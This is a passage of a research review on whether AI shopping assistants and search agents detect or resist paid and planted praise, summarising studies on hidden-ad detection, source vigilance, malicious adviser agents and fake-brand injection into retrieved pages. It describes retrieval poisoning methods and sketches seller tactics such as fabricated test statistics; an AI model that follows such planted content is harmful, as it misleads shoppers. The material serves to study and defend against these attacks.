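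Researchers can get around the labelling problem by using posts that influencers have already disclosed as advertisements. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*. They took 592 Instagram posts that Dutch influencers had properly disclosed as advertisements and deleted the disclosures. They added 551 posts by the same influencers without a proper disclosure, of which experts judged 127 to be hidden advertisements and 424 to be ordinary posts.

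The models did much better here than on CHASM. Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite reached an F1 of 0.93 and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano 0.92, both without task-specific training. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88, slightly ahead of gpt-4.1-nano. The top two models are newer than GPT-4o, but they are small versions, and newer models have since replaced them.

The high scores may depend heavily on a shortcut. Influencers tend to tag the brand that pays them, and 91% of the disclosed advertisements and 94% of the hidden ones mentioned another account, compared with 13% of the ordinary posts. At those rates, a rule that flagged every post with a mention would have an F1 of about 0.92. This doesn't prove that the models used the rule, but it shows that a high score requires little understanding of the posts. The rule also wouldn't help detect someone posing as a purifier owner on Reddit,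 who has no reason to tag the manufacturer.

On 95 posts where the experts had disagreed or been unsure, the language models' F1 fell by more than 10 points. The word-frequency classifier's fell by more than 30, so the language models seem to help in difficult cases. Gemini did about as well on hidden advertisements (93%) as on disclosed ones (94%), while gpt-5-nano did worse on the hidden ones than the word-frequency classifier. The labels for hidden advertisements are again based on expert opinion, without payment records.

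Gui and colleagues also asked the models to justify their answers under the Dutch advertising code. Giving the models the text of the code made their explanations more helpful but didn't consistently improve their classifications. The team concludes that the models rely on their existing sense of what advertising sounds like and don't really apply the rules. A lawyer on the team compared their reasoning to that of a "rather poorly performing first-year law student". If a moderator removes a post on a model's advice, a muddled justification makes the decision hard to defend to the person who wrote the post, even when the label is accurate.

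### Advertisements in unfamiliar styles

Advertisers can change how they write once they know what a detector looks for. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, simulated this with advertisements inside AI answers. They used an existing collection of answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, into which language models had inserted promotions for real products and services. They trained seven detectors on these answers, then had language models rewrite the promotions in the test answers in four styles, each either overt or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason. A covert, rational promotion might list a travel company as one option among several and mention its low fares.

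Some detectors performed poorly. This table shows the share of advertisements they caught, first in the familiar style and then in the covert, rational style written by a newer set of models, including gpt-5-mini and llama-4-maverick.

| Detector | Familiar style | Covert, rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which looks at which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, which compares pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
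| ModernBERT, labelling each word in context | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Covert advertisements were harder to find than overt ones in nearly every comparison, and rational appeals were usually harder to find than emotional ones. A shill post saying that a purifier is quiet and has cheap filters would therefore probably be harder to catch than one calling it life-changing, but it would also be more useful to a shopper if it were true.

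ModernBERT's result is the most encouraging in this area, and it shows that a detector can still work after a change of style. The task was unusually favourable, though, because the detectors were trained on more than 10,000 labelled advertisements and the researchers knew for certain which answers contained one. Each advertisement was also added to an already complete answer, so a detector could look for words that didn't belong. A shill comment on Reddit is often entirely promotion, with no neutral text for contrast.

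### What a flag is worth

As with the Amazon products, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if few posts are paid. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts about purifiers are paid, and that a detector catches 80% of paid posts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. It flags 80 paid posts and 90 genuine ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct.

| Paid posts among 1,000 | Paid posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
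|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

This is close to GPT-4o's result on CHASM, where about an eighth of the posts were advertisements and 46% of the posts it flagged were ads. Ott and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both used sets that were half fake, probably a far higher share than on most forums. When Mukherjee and colleagues kept the natural mix of Yelp hotel reviews, 14% of which Yelp had filtered, the F1 score was 0.32, compared with up to 0.69 on an even split. Part of that drop came from training on so few fakes.

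Reducing false positives raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching more paid posts does. If the detector in the example caught every paid post, 53% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 80% but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts instead of 10%, 64% would be correct. With the trained Qwen model's detection and false-positive rates, about 74% would be correct.

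A detector too unreliable to justify an accusation can still improve the evidence an assistant uses. Removing all 170 flagged posts leaves 830, of which 20 are paid. This lowers the paid share from 10% to 2.4%, but also removes a tenth of the genuine posts.

The effect of filtering also depends on which genuine posts are removed. Suppose that all the paid posts and 600 of the 900 genuine posts (67%) favour the purifier. Before filtering, 70% of all posts are favourable. The errors on CHASM and the human bias against glowing reviews make it plausible that the false positives are all posts by enthusiastic owners. In that case, 530 of the remaining 830 posts are favourable, or 64%. Filtering has turned a three-point overestimate into an underestimate of about the same size.

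## Do models discount praise from someone who stands to gain?

A model that can't identify paid posts could still give sound advice if it were cautious about praise from people who stand to gain. Psychologists call this caution vigilance, where listeners consider a speaker's competence and motives when deciding how much to believe them. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) summarises research on people that treats competence and motives separately. For example, a purifier salesman may know the machine thoroughly but have a strong reason to exaggerate, while a neighbour with nothing to gain may know little about it. Judging motives means considering both the speaker's intentions towards the listener and incentives such as a commission.

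### How a rational listener treats paid advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a mathematical model of a rational listener. The listener assumes that a speaker cares about two things, the result for the listener (R_L) and the result for the speaker (R_S). The speaker's benevolence, λ, sets the balance between them:

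V = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about personal gain. Speakers tend to say whatever would produce the highest V if a trusting listener acted on it. The vigilant listener knows this and uses Bayes' rule to judge the product, based on how much more likely this speaker would be to recommend a good product than a bad one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good purifier is worth +1 to the buyer and a bad one −1, a commission is worth +1 to the speaker, and saying nothing is worth 0. Let λ be 0.8 for a close friend and 0.2 for a stranger. Let the chance of a recommendation be 1/(1 + e^(−3V)), so that speakers usually, but not always, choose the better option.

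| Speaker | Recommends a good purifier | Recommends a bad purifier | Factor for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no commission | 92% | 8% | 11.0 |
| Friend, commission | 95% | 14% | 6.7 |
| Stranger, no commission | 65% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Stranger, commission | 95% | 86% | 1.1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio. A friend's advice keeps much of its value despite the commission, but a paid stranger's advice is nearly worthless, though not harmful, because the stranger would have praised almost anything. A rational listener who hears it should stay close to the opinion they already had.

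In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge old criminal trials in which the prosecution gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. People often depart from Bayes' rule, for example by staying too close to their prior beliefs, but the larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, roughly followed it without being instructed to. However, the models eventually saw all the evidence, so the study tested how they weigh evidence more than whether they distrust a prosecutor.

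### When the model knows the motive

Wu and colleagues first used a guessing game. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained, and the first player had an easier version with the same answer. The second player then saw either the first player's advice or, by spying, the first player's real answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the spied answer than towards the advice, and they gave advice more weight when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

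Step-by-step reasoning made both models shift further towards the other player's number. They shifted by more than 60% in three of four cases, while people shifted by 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers.

The second experiment is closer to shopping. Someone recommends a financial, property or medical option, and the prompt tells the model who the person is, such as a stranger or a friend, and how much they earn from the recommendation, up to $1,000. Ten models rated the option under each of 16 combinations of speaker and reward. In separate conversations, they rated how trustworthy each speaker was and how good each reward was. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the rational listener's formula and checked whether the models' ratings of the option rose and fell as it predicted.

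The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four matched human answers even more closely, at 0.92 to 0.94. Three small models scored only 0.29 to 0.61. The reasoning models did worse than the four large conventional ones, with about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when, like a shopping assistant, it was helping a user who had received it.

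A high correlation shows that a model adjusts in the right direction as the stakes change, but not that it adjusts enough. If a model rated every option two points too high, whether or not the recommendation was paid, its correlation would stay the same.

A declared interest also affects what models buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and randomly attached tags to products in eight categories. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one tagged "Overall Pick". Because the tags were assigned at random, neither was evidence of quality in this store. The models may penalize "Sponsored" too heavily in a real store, where the tag only means that the seller paid for the position.

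### Real sponsorships

The agreement with the rational listener almost disappeared when Wu and colleagues switched to real advertising. They took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products such as VPNs and nutrition drinks, and removed the brand names so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product's quality, how much the deal benefited the channel, and how trustworthy the channel was. Across twelve combinations of model and instructions, the correlation with the rational listener ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

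Some of this drop probably comes from the material, because correlations shrink when the things being compared differ less. In the earlier experiment, the rewards ranged from nothing to $1,000 and the speakers from strangers to partners, but every YouTube channel here had a sponsor. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have considered the speaker's competence, which the researchers' formula leaves out.

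The researchers suspected that the extra detail in real transcripts distracted the models, so they added a sentence asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, with attention to its intentions and incentives. Correlations rose in all twelve combinations, significantly in eight, but the best was only 0.31. The models also seemed to do better on short transcripts than on long ones. That evidence is less reliable than it looks, because six of the 24 correlations in the comparison equal zero to fourteen decimal places, which suggests that some ratings hardly varied.

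Newer models have replaced all the ones Wu and colleagues tested, so we can't infer much from their results about the size of the problem today. But the gap between models' performance in simple scenarios and on real advertising is a good reason to be suspicious of any vigilance test that states the motive explicitly.

### Advice from someone with a hidden aim

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026; first posted in February, revised in October) tested much newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each worked as an agent on three kinds of task. In the shopping task, the agent had to find the best deal among several listings for the same item, one of which was a real scam that Facebook Marketplace or Kijiji had later removed. The other tasks were finding a safe download among dangerous websites and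 choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw.

A second model, GPT-5, sent the agent suggestions at every step. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from that answer. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of tasks on average. Honest advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 percentage points, to about 31%. On the shopping task, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 46.1 points. Across all tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least (27.8 points) and DeepSeek V4 Flash the most (48.3).

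Being good at a task gave little protection against malicious advice. Across the 18 pairs of model and task, the correlation between success without advice and success under malicious advice was 0.28. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.65, so there may be no link or a moderate one. However, Wu and colleagues found that large models were more vigilant than small ones. Perhaps vigilance requires a basic level of ability and further ability adds little, although the two studies measure different things.

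When asked, the agents could usually tell good suggestions from bad ones. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and honest ones 0.54. However, the agents often didn't act in line with their ratings.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with evidence instead of advice. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One analyst supported an outlying estimate with a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this flaw every time it reviewed the analyst's claim alone. In the full conversation, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst.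 Across the six models, which also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

An astroturfer could exploit this by commenting that a purifier "cut particles by 99.97% across 14 nights of testing", which sounds like a measurement even if nobody tested the purifier.

Robinson and colleagues warned the agents that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and told them to follow it only if they believed it was correct. This recovered 25 of the 46 points lost in the shopping task. A more elaborate system recovered 45 by having the model choose its own action and estimate the value of the suggested one in separate conversations, without seeing the adviser's wording. But when the advice was honest, the warning lowered scores by an average of 15.6 points across all three tasks, and the system lowered them by 17.2.

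Pradhan and Goley report the same trade-off and describe the effect of their warnings as blanket scepticism, though their results for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, are slightly better than that. On a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely, an instruction to check the statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures on the model by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05.

The adviser in *Under the Influence* is a harsher test than most shill posts. It had the right answer, tailored its advice to each situation and faced no competing advice, whereas a planted comment about a purifier usually appears alongside other people's opinions. The shopping results also come from only ten sets of listings.

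### Popularity, experts and marketing language

Sellers can also influence a model with a single sentence in a product description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such sentences are worth. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happens at a 10% higher price, the sentence is worth 10%. They placed each sentence equally often on either product and in either position, because models tend to favour whichever option comes first.

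The table gives the headphone results, collected between July and September 2026. The two popularity claims mention over 10,000 and over 100,000 customers. Jev is a model that outputs a choice directly instead of writing text.

| Model | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | No. 1 best-seller, 100,000 customers | "Recommended by audio experts" | "Only a few left in stock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
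| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If the GPT-4o result carried over to a $200 purifier, praise from an unnamed group of experts would be worth about $40. Vague praise had far less effect. With GPT-4o, "A popular choice" added 0.7% and "A product that people love" added 1.1%. The experts' field also mattered, since coffee experts added 21.6% to a coffee machine and audio experts only 1.9%.

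The measure also depends on how sensitive a model is to price, so comparisons between models need care. When one of two identical products was priced 10% higher, Nova Micro chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, so its very large figures mostly reflect indifference to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose the more expensive one, which partly explains its small figures. It still tended to prefer the expert-endorsed headphones when the prices were equal.

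A high figure also doesn't prove that a model made a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true, and a product that 10,000 people chose may well be better. But the only source for the claim was the product's own description. One description said "Our best-selling model", and a vigilant reader would question that claim because "our" suggests the seller wrote it.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200 shopping cases in which one product met every requirement and the alternatives each missed one. They added a cue to an inferior product, so that following the cue was always wrong, and measured the change in the model's accuracy in percentage points.

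| Model | Popularity claim | Invented prestigious brand | Marketing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −24.0 | −10.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −24.5 | −9.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −19.5 | −8.5 | −18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −18.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 |

The popularity result for Gemini 3 Pro may be an underestimate, since the accuracies printed beside it, 84.0% and 55.5%, are 28.5 points apart.

Both studies find that claims about sales have a strong effect, and most models in both ignore pressure to hurry. GPT-4o's results seem to conflict, with a gain of only 1.6% from scarcity in one study and a loss of 18 points from marketing language in the other. But the marketing phrases included "Flash Sale: 90% OFF", and a model that weighs price has some reason to respond to that. For the "authority" cue, Tang and colleagues used a made-up super brand, while Buecheler and colleagues used expert recommendations.

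Planted praise can have less effect when one product is clearly better. In a hiring version of the test, a false endorsement from an authority lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points when the best candidate was ahead on one of three criteria, but made no real difference when the candidate was ahead on two. By analogy, planted praise should matter most when two purifiers are similar, which is also when choosing the wrong one hurts the buyer least.

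Unlike Robinson and colleagues, Tang and colleagues also trained models to ignore the cue. They used 50 hiring examples that explained why the cue was irrelevant, and trained two 14-billion-parameter models. A false endorsement lowered the accuracy of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 12.7 points before training and 5.3 points after. For Qwen2.5-14B, the loss fell from 3.3 points to 2.0, and most of that model's improvement came from choosing better even without a cue. The training covered the same kinds of trick as the test, so it may not help against new ones.

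### Declared and concealed interests

A model only has to use the information it's given when a reviewer discloses that the manufacturer sent the purifier for free, but when a shill discloses nothing, it first has to infer that the writer might stand to gain. It doesn't need to identify the shill, since it could discount every anonymous recommendation a little, as a shopper can by guessing what share are planted.

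Good results when interests are declared are therefore weak evidence of how models will do when interests are concealed. GPT-4o offers the most direct comparison because three of these studies tested it. It closely matched the rational listener when a scenario stated the reward, but it accepted a higher price because of a seller's unsupported claim, and such claims often led it to choose a worse product.

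DeepSeek-R1's results make the link look even weaker. The model was far less consistent than GPT-4o when the motive was explicit, yet it lost slightly less accuracy to popularity claims and false prestige, and none to marketing language. But two models are too few to establish a pattern. A careful reader can also guess that a seller wrote a product description, so the motive is less hidden than in a shill post on Reddit, which lacks that clue.

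A fairer test would show the same models three versions of the same purifier comment: one that admits a payment, one that hides it but leaves traces, and one from a genuine owner. It would then compare the models' recommendations. None of these studies did that, and none included OpenAI's newer gpt-6-astra. The nearest evidence is from Robinson and colleagues, whose agents had no information about the adviser's motive and mostly followed bad advice that they could recognise as bad when asked. Even in that study, performance in one setting did not reliably predict performance in another. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's performance by only 10 points when choosing code but by 75 when navigating websites, although there were just four website tasks.

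An assistant that properly discounts praise only when the interest behind it is declared also gives sellers a reason to hide their interests. In the earlier example of the friend and the stranger, it would give a paid stranger's praise a factor of 1.1 if the stranger disclosed the commission and 1.8 if not. A reviewer who mentions receiving a free purifier would therefore have less influence than one who breaks the disclosure rules by hiding it.

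## How often does planted praise become a recommendation?

A shill comment can change a recommendation only if the assistant retrieves the page, receives the part containing the comment, and names the product in its answer. Several research teams have measured these steps by altering pages before they reach a model, which avoids putting anything fake on the live web. Their results range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the product and how much of the page they changed.

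### Reaching the assistant

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put 176 questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, open-source agents that run many searches and then write a report with citations. The questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch in Detroit, each worded in many ways. User-generated content made up 17% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. More than half of this content came from Reddit.

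The agents often retrieved the same pages for different questions. For every agent, at least ten of the 11 groups had a UGC page that the agent retrieved for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. A comment on such a page can reach shoppers who word their questions differently.

User-generated content (UGC) may be most common at the top of the results. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten pages for each of 225 product questions in Chinese. UGC made up 23% of all results but 52% of first-ranked results. Both figures are minimums, because Luo and Chen counted every site they hadn't classified as commercial.

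Outsiders know much less about commercial research agents, because they can see only the pages an agent cites. On the Cornell Tech questions, UGC accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 citations out of 748). OpenAI's agent may avoid forums, or it may read them and cite something else. Zhang and colleagues didn't plant recommendations for these two agents, because that would have meant posting false ones where real people could find them.

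### From a snippet to a report

For the three open agents, the team intercepted the search results instead. Whenever an agent retrieved a chosen UGC page on its own, the software ended the snippet with about 13 extra words recommending a product or service that doesn't exist. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

The table separates exposure (the agent received the altered snippet), citation (the report cited that page) and mention (the report named the invented product).

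| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's headline result of 38–51%, from the last column, is how often reports mentioned the invented product when their agent had received the altered snippet. The abstract calls this a citation rate, but it is a mention rate. Across all reports, the product appeared in 22–37%.

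These overall rates depend heavily on how often an agent retrieves the altered page. The team altered the UGC page that each agent had retrieved most often for that topic, and a typical shill comment would be on a page that agents retrieve less often. If an assistant retrieved the page for only 5% of questions but otherwise behaved like Co-STORM, the invented product would appear in about 2.5% of its answers.

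Citations were a poor measure of how much the planted praise influenced a report. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the page, but named the invented product in only half of those cases. It copies every snippet into its notes, and a report can cite a Reddit thread for something a genuine user wrote there.

The rate also varied widely by topic. When STORM received the altered snippet, it named the invented company in every report on roadside assistance and the invented currency in none of the reports on cryptocurrency. The vacuum cleaner questions are the closest to asking which of two air purifiers is better. In that group, Co-STORM named the invented product in 14% of exposed reports and STORM in 18%, but these figures are rough because the group had only 11 questions.

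A low rate makes sense there, because a question about two named products gives an assistant little reason to mention a third. But the experiment didn't test what happens when the seller of one of the two vacuum cleaners plants praise for its own model. A shopper would also find that harder to notice, since the answer would name both models anyway.

Longer pages gave only modest protection. In another test, the team gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 words of promotion to the end of up to three of them. The promotion made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. Co-STORM still named the invented product in 53% of exposed reports, STORM in 41% and OmniThink in 30%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the snippet test, because the planted text was ten times as long and could be on more pages.

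After the r/Biohackers moderators restricted peptide posts, the team ran a further test on supplements. It adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take peptides and other substances with little evidence behind them. The altered snippets praised a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the questions and named the compound in 46 reports, which is 10% of all the questions but nearly half of those where it received the text.

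Because these rates were measured on GPT-4o-mini, they may not apply to a current assistant, which might handle a stray recommendation more carefully. The rates could also be too low because the team always put its text at the end of the snippet or thread, the least favourable place for a seller, or too high because the planted text never had to get past a moderator.

### Mentions without praise

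A newer small model also mentioned invented brands in its answers, even when the text didn't recommend them. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) took 1,000 informational articles and told a model to rewrite one sentence in each to include an invented brand, without endorsing it or claiming it was superior. They then asked a separate set of questions that never named the brand and measured how often it appeared in the answers.

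When the question was broad and the brand suited the article's subject, the passage containing the brand reached the top ten search results 48% of the time. GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 35% of its answers and recommended it in 25%. Four smaller or older open models recommended it in 14% to 19%. "Recommended" is defined broadly here to include presenting the brand as something the reader could consider, and GPT-5-mini judged which answers qualified.

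The brand also had little competition, because Kriplani and Wang left out product round-ups, comparison pages and articles that already named many brands. On the open web, a purifier mentioned once in an article about dust would compete with dozens of pages about purifiers. The experiment is better evidence about how a brand can get into general advice than about how it can win a product comparison.

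### A made-up brand in genuine reviews

The broadest test of capable models is FORGE, the benchmark that Luo and Chen built from their 225 products in 15 categories, including phones, skincare and restaurants. For each product, they took the top three of the ten saved pages and replaced the most prominent real brand on each with an invented one, leaving the rest of the text, the page's rank and its address unchanged. They then gave a model all ten pages and asked for five recommendations. For example, praise for a real screen protector became praise for the invented brand "Langyu".

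The fooled rate is the share of model and product pairs in which the answer names the planted fake brand. It averaged 42.7% across 12 models. The table also shows how often the fake took first place, and the results of a smaller test on 75 products in which the researchers left the real brands in place and inserted a promotional paragraph into each of the three pages.

| Model | Brand swapped: fake named | Brand swapped: fake ranked first | Paragraph inserted: fake named |
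|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% | 23% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% | 44% |
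| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 73.8% | 53% | 51% |

When a model named a fake brand, it put the brand first 57% of the time and in the top three 84% of the time, and it almost never warned against it. The fake brands therefore usually got more than a place on a list of five, which would be a fairly weak recommendation. The measure seems sound, because the models didn't name a fake brand in any of the 275 answers they gave with the original pages.

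Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the fake three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. But I wouldn't choose an assistant by this ranking, because it changed with the language. In a smaller English test on smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants, Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 60%, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories. GPT-5.4 had the lowest English rate, at 40%. Each model answered only 30 questions in English, so modest differences between them mean little.

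The inserted paragraph is the closest of these tests to a shill comment in a real thread. It was less effective than the swap for ten of the 12 models, perhaps because the genuine brands were still there to recommend. GPT-5.4 never named the fake brand. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 named it more often than they did after the swap, and it isn't clear why. In a third version, a fake review replaced the whole text of each of the three pages. The average rose to 78%, and GLM-4.6V-Flash named the fake every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, at 24%, half its rate for swapped brands.

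FORGE's main test uses genuine reviews with the brand name changed, so it doesn't measure whether a model can spot astroturfing. The reviewer may have owned the product and had no reason to exaggerate, and the account that posted the review may have an ordinary history. A model that could detect every paid post would accept such a page and could still recommend the fake brand. The only warning sign is that the brand is unknown, which is also true of an honest company that launched last month.

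The Cornell Tech experiment has a related gap, because it didn't compare its added promotional text with a sincere customer's comment of the same length. The mention rate of 38–51% could therefore reflect gullibility or just the ordinary use of evidence. An agent that never mentioned a restaurant based on a single Reddit comment would miss some good restaurants.

### One page or several

The claim in the title *One Polluted Page Is Enough* comes from a narrower test than the results in the table above. Luo and Chen tested a single altered page on only six open models, and only for digital products, which include phones, home appliances and electronic accessories. These are among the categories where models named fake brands least often, so one page might have a larger effect in other categories.

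A single altered page, placed first, led GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral to each name the fake brand for 27% of products. The rate was 11% for Qwen3.6-27B, 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2% for each of the other two Qwen models. Each rate comes from 45 products, so 2% is one answer.

Rank made a large difference. The same change to any one page ranked second to tenth produced an average fooled rate of only 1–4%. UGC filled about half of the first places in these searches, so the most influential result is often a page where anyone can write. But adding a comment near the bottom of a top-ranked thread is a much smaller change than replacing the thread's main brand throughout.

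The six models named the fake brand more often when more pages were altered, for 16% to 64% of these products with three altered pages and 44% to 100% with all ten. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest rate with all ten, leaving the fake brand out of more than half its answers even though the most prominent brand on every page was invented.

### What the model already knows about brands

In FORGE, the fooled rate varied as much between product categories as between models. Averaged over the 12 models, it was 81.7% for dining and 22.8% for phones and computers. Supplements were near the top at 60.0%, and home appliances, which presumably include air purifiers, were near the bottom at 30.0%.

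Luo and Chen attribute this to the models' prior knowledge. They asked the six open models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how much the models agreed on brands. Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. A model can weigh a page praising an unknown phone brand against its prior knowledge of which brands are good, but it has no such knowledge of restaurants in Shenzhen, the city in the dining questions.

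Crowding could also explain this pattern. In the four models checked for this, the number of different real brands on a category's pages predicted the fooled rate at least as well as the model's own brand knowledge did. When the pages already mention many restaurants, one more unfamiliar name gives a model little reason for suspicion, regardless of its brand knowledge. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because there are only 15 categories and the well-known brands are concentrated in the less crowded ones.

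The controlled test by Monaco and colleagues avoids this problem because it changed only the names on the page. Invented brand and product names lowered a page by an average of 0.44 places in a ranking of five, and most of that drop came from the brand name. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places higher than an invented one, but a famous brand did not rank clearly higher than the little-known one. Pages seem to benefit when the model recognizes the brand at all.

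A half-place advantage gives an established brand little protection when the evidence favours a newcomer. In *Incumbent Advantage*, the real brand won every contest against invented rivals when the products differed only in name, but it lost some once they differed in other ways. An invented brand could win about half its contests with a customer rating roughly 0.075 stars higher, less than the gap between 4.3 and 4.4.

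The lead didn't have to be genuine, either. With the specifications identical again, adding made-up clinical evidence to the invented brand's description let it beat the real one in 73% of trials. User testimonials did so in 51%, though the models differed widely:

| Model | Made-up clinical evidence | User testimonials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 81% |

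Without any persuasive text, the invented brand was recommended about 4% of the time. A brand name therefore matters mostly when products otherwise look equal, and planted praise can make one look better. Claude Sonnet's resistance to testimonials is encouraging, but it recommended the invented brand more than half the time when the text cited invented clinical evidence.

### Familiar products with hidden flaws

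Brand knowledge offers no obvious protection when the product is real but a bad choice. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 shopping questions in six categories, including air purifiers. Each question came with product requirements. The researchers picked real products that were worse choices than the best one available and in many cases failed a requirement outright. They then had a model write one misleading source for each product, as if the seller controlled it. All the other sources stayed truthful.

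The effect was far larger than FORGE's single-page result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash put the product in its top three 4.6% of the time when the seller's source was honest about the flaw and 72.6% when the source was misleading. The product it ranked first failed at least one of the shopper's requirements in 73% of cases, up from 23%.

Misleading sources raised the recommendation rates of three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Devstral Small 2, from between 3% and 13% to between 78% and 91%. One of these sources, a seller's page written to look like an independent buying guide, is close to astroturfing. It raised Gemma's rate from 3.4% to 80.7%.

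Both studies tested Qwen3.6-27B, and its results varied greatly with the task. In FORGE, one altered page in first place led it to name a fake brand for 11% of digital products. In *SafeGEO*, one misleading source got a flawed product into its top three 78% of the time. The *SafeGEO* products were already on the model's shortlist, and the source directly addressed the shopper's request. FORGE's fake brands had to displace products that were familiar to the model and still supported by the other nine pages.

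A seller on a forum could do something similar by answering the question a shopper is likely to ask. If someone wants a purifier quiet enough for a nursery, a false comment that the seller's purifier is silent at night may be more likely than general praise to get it recommended.

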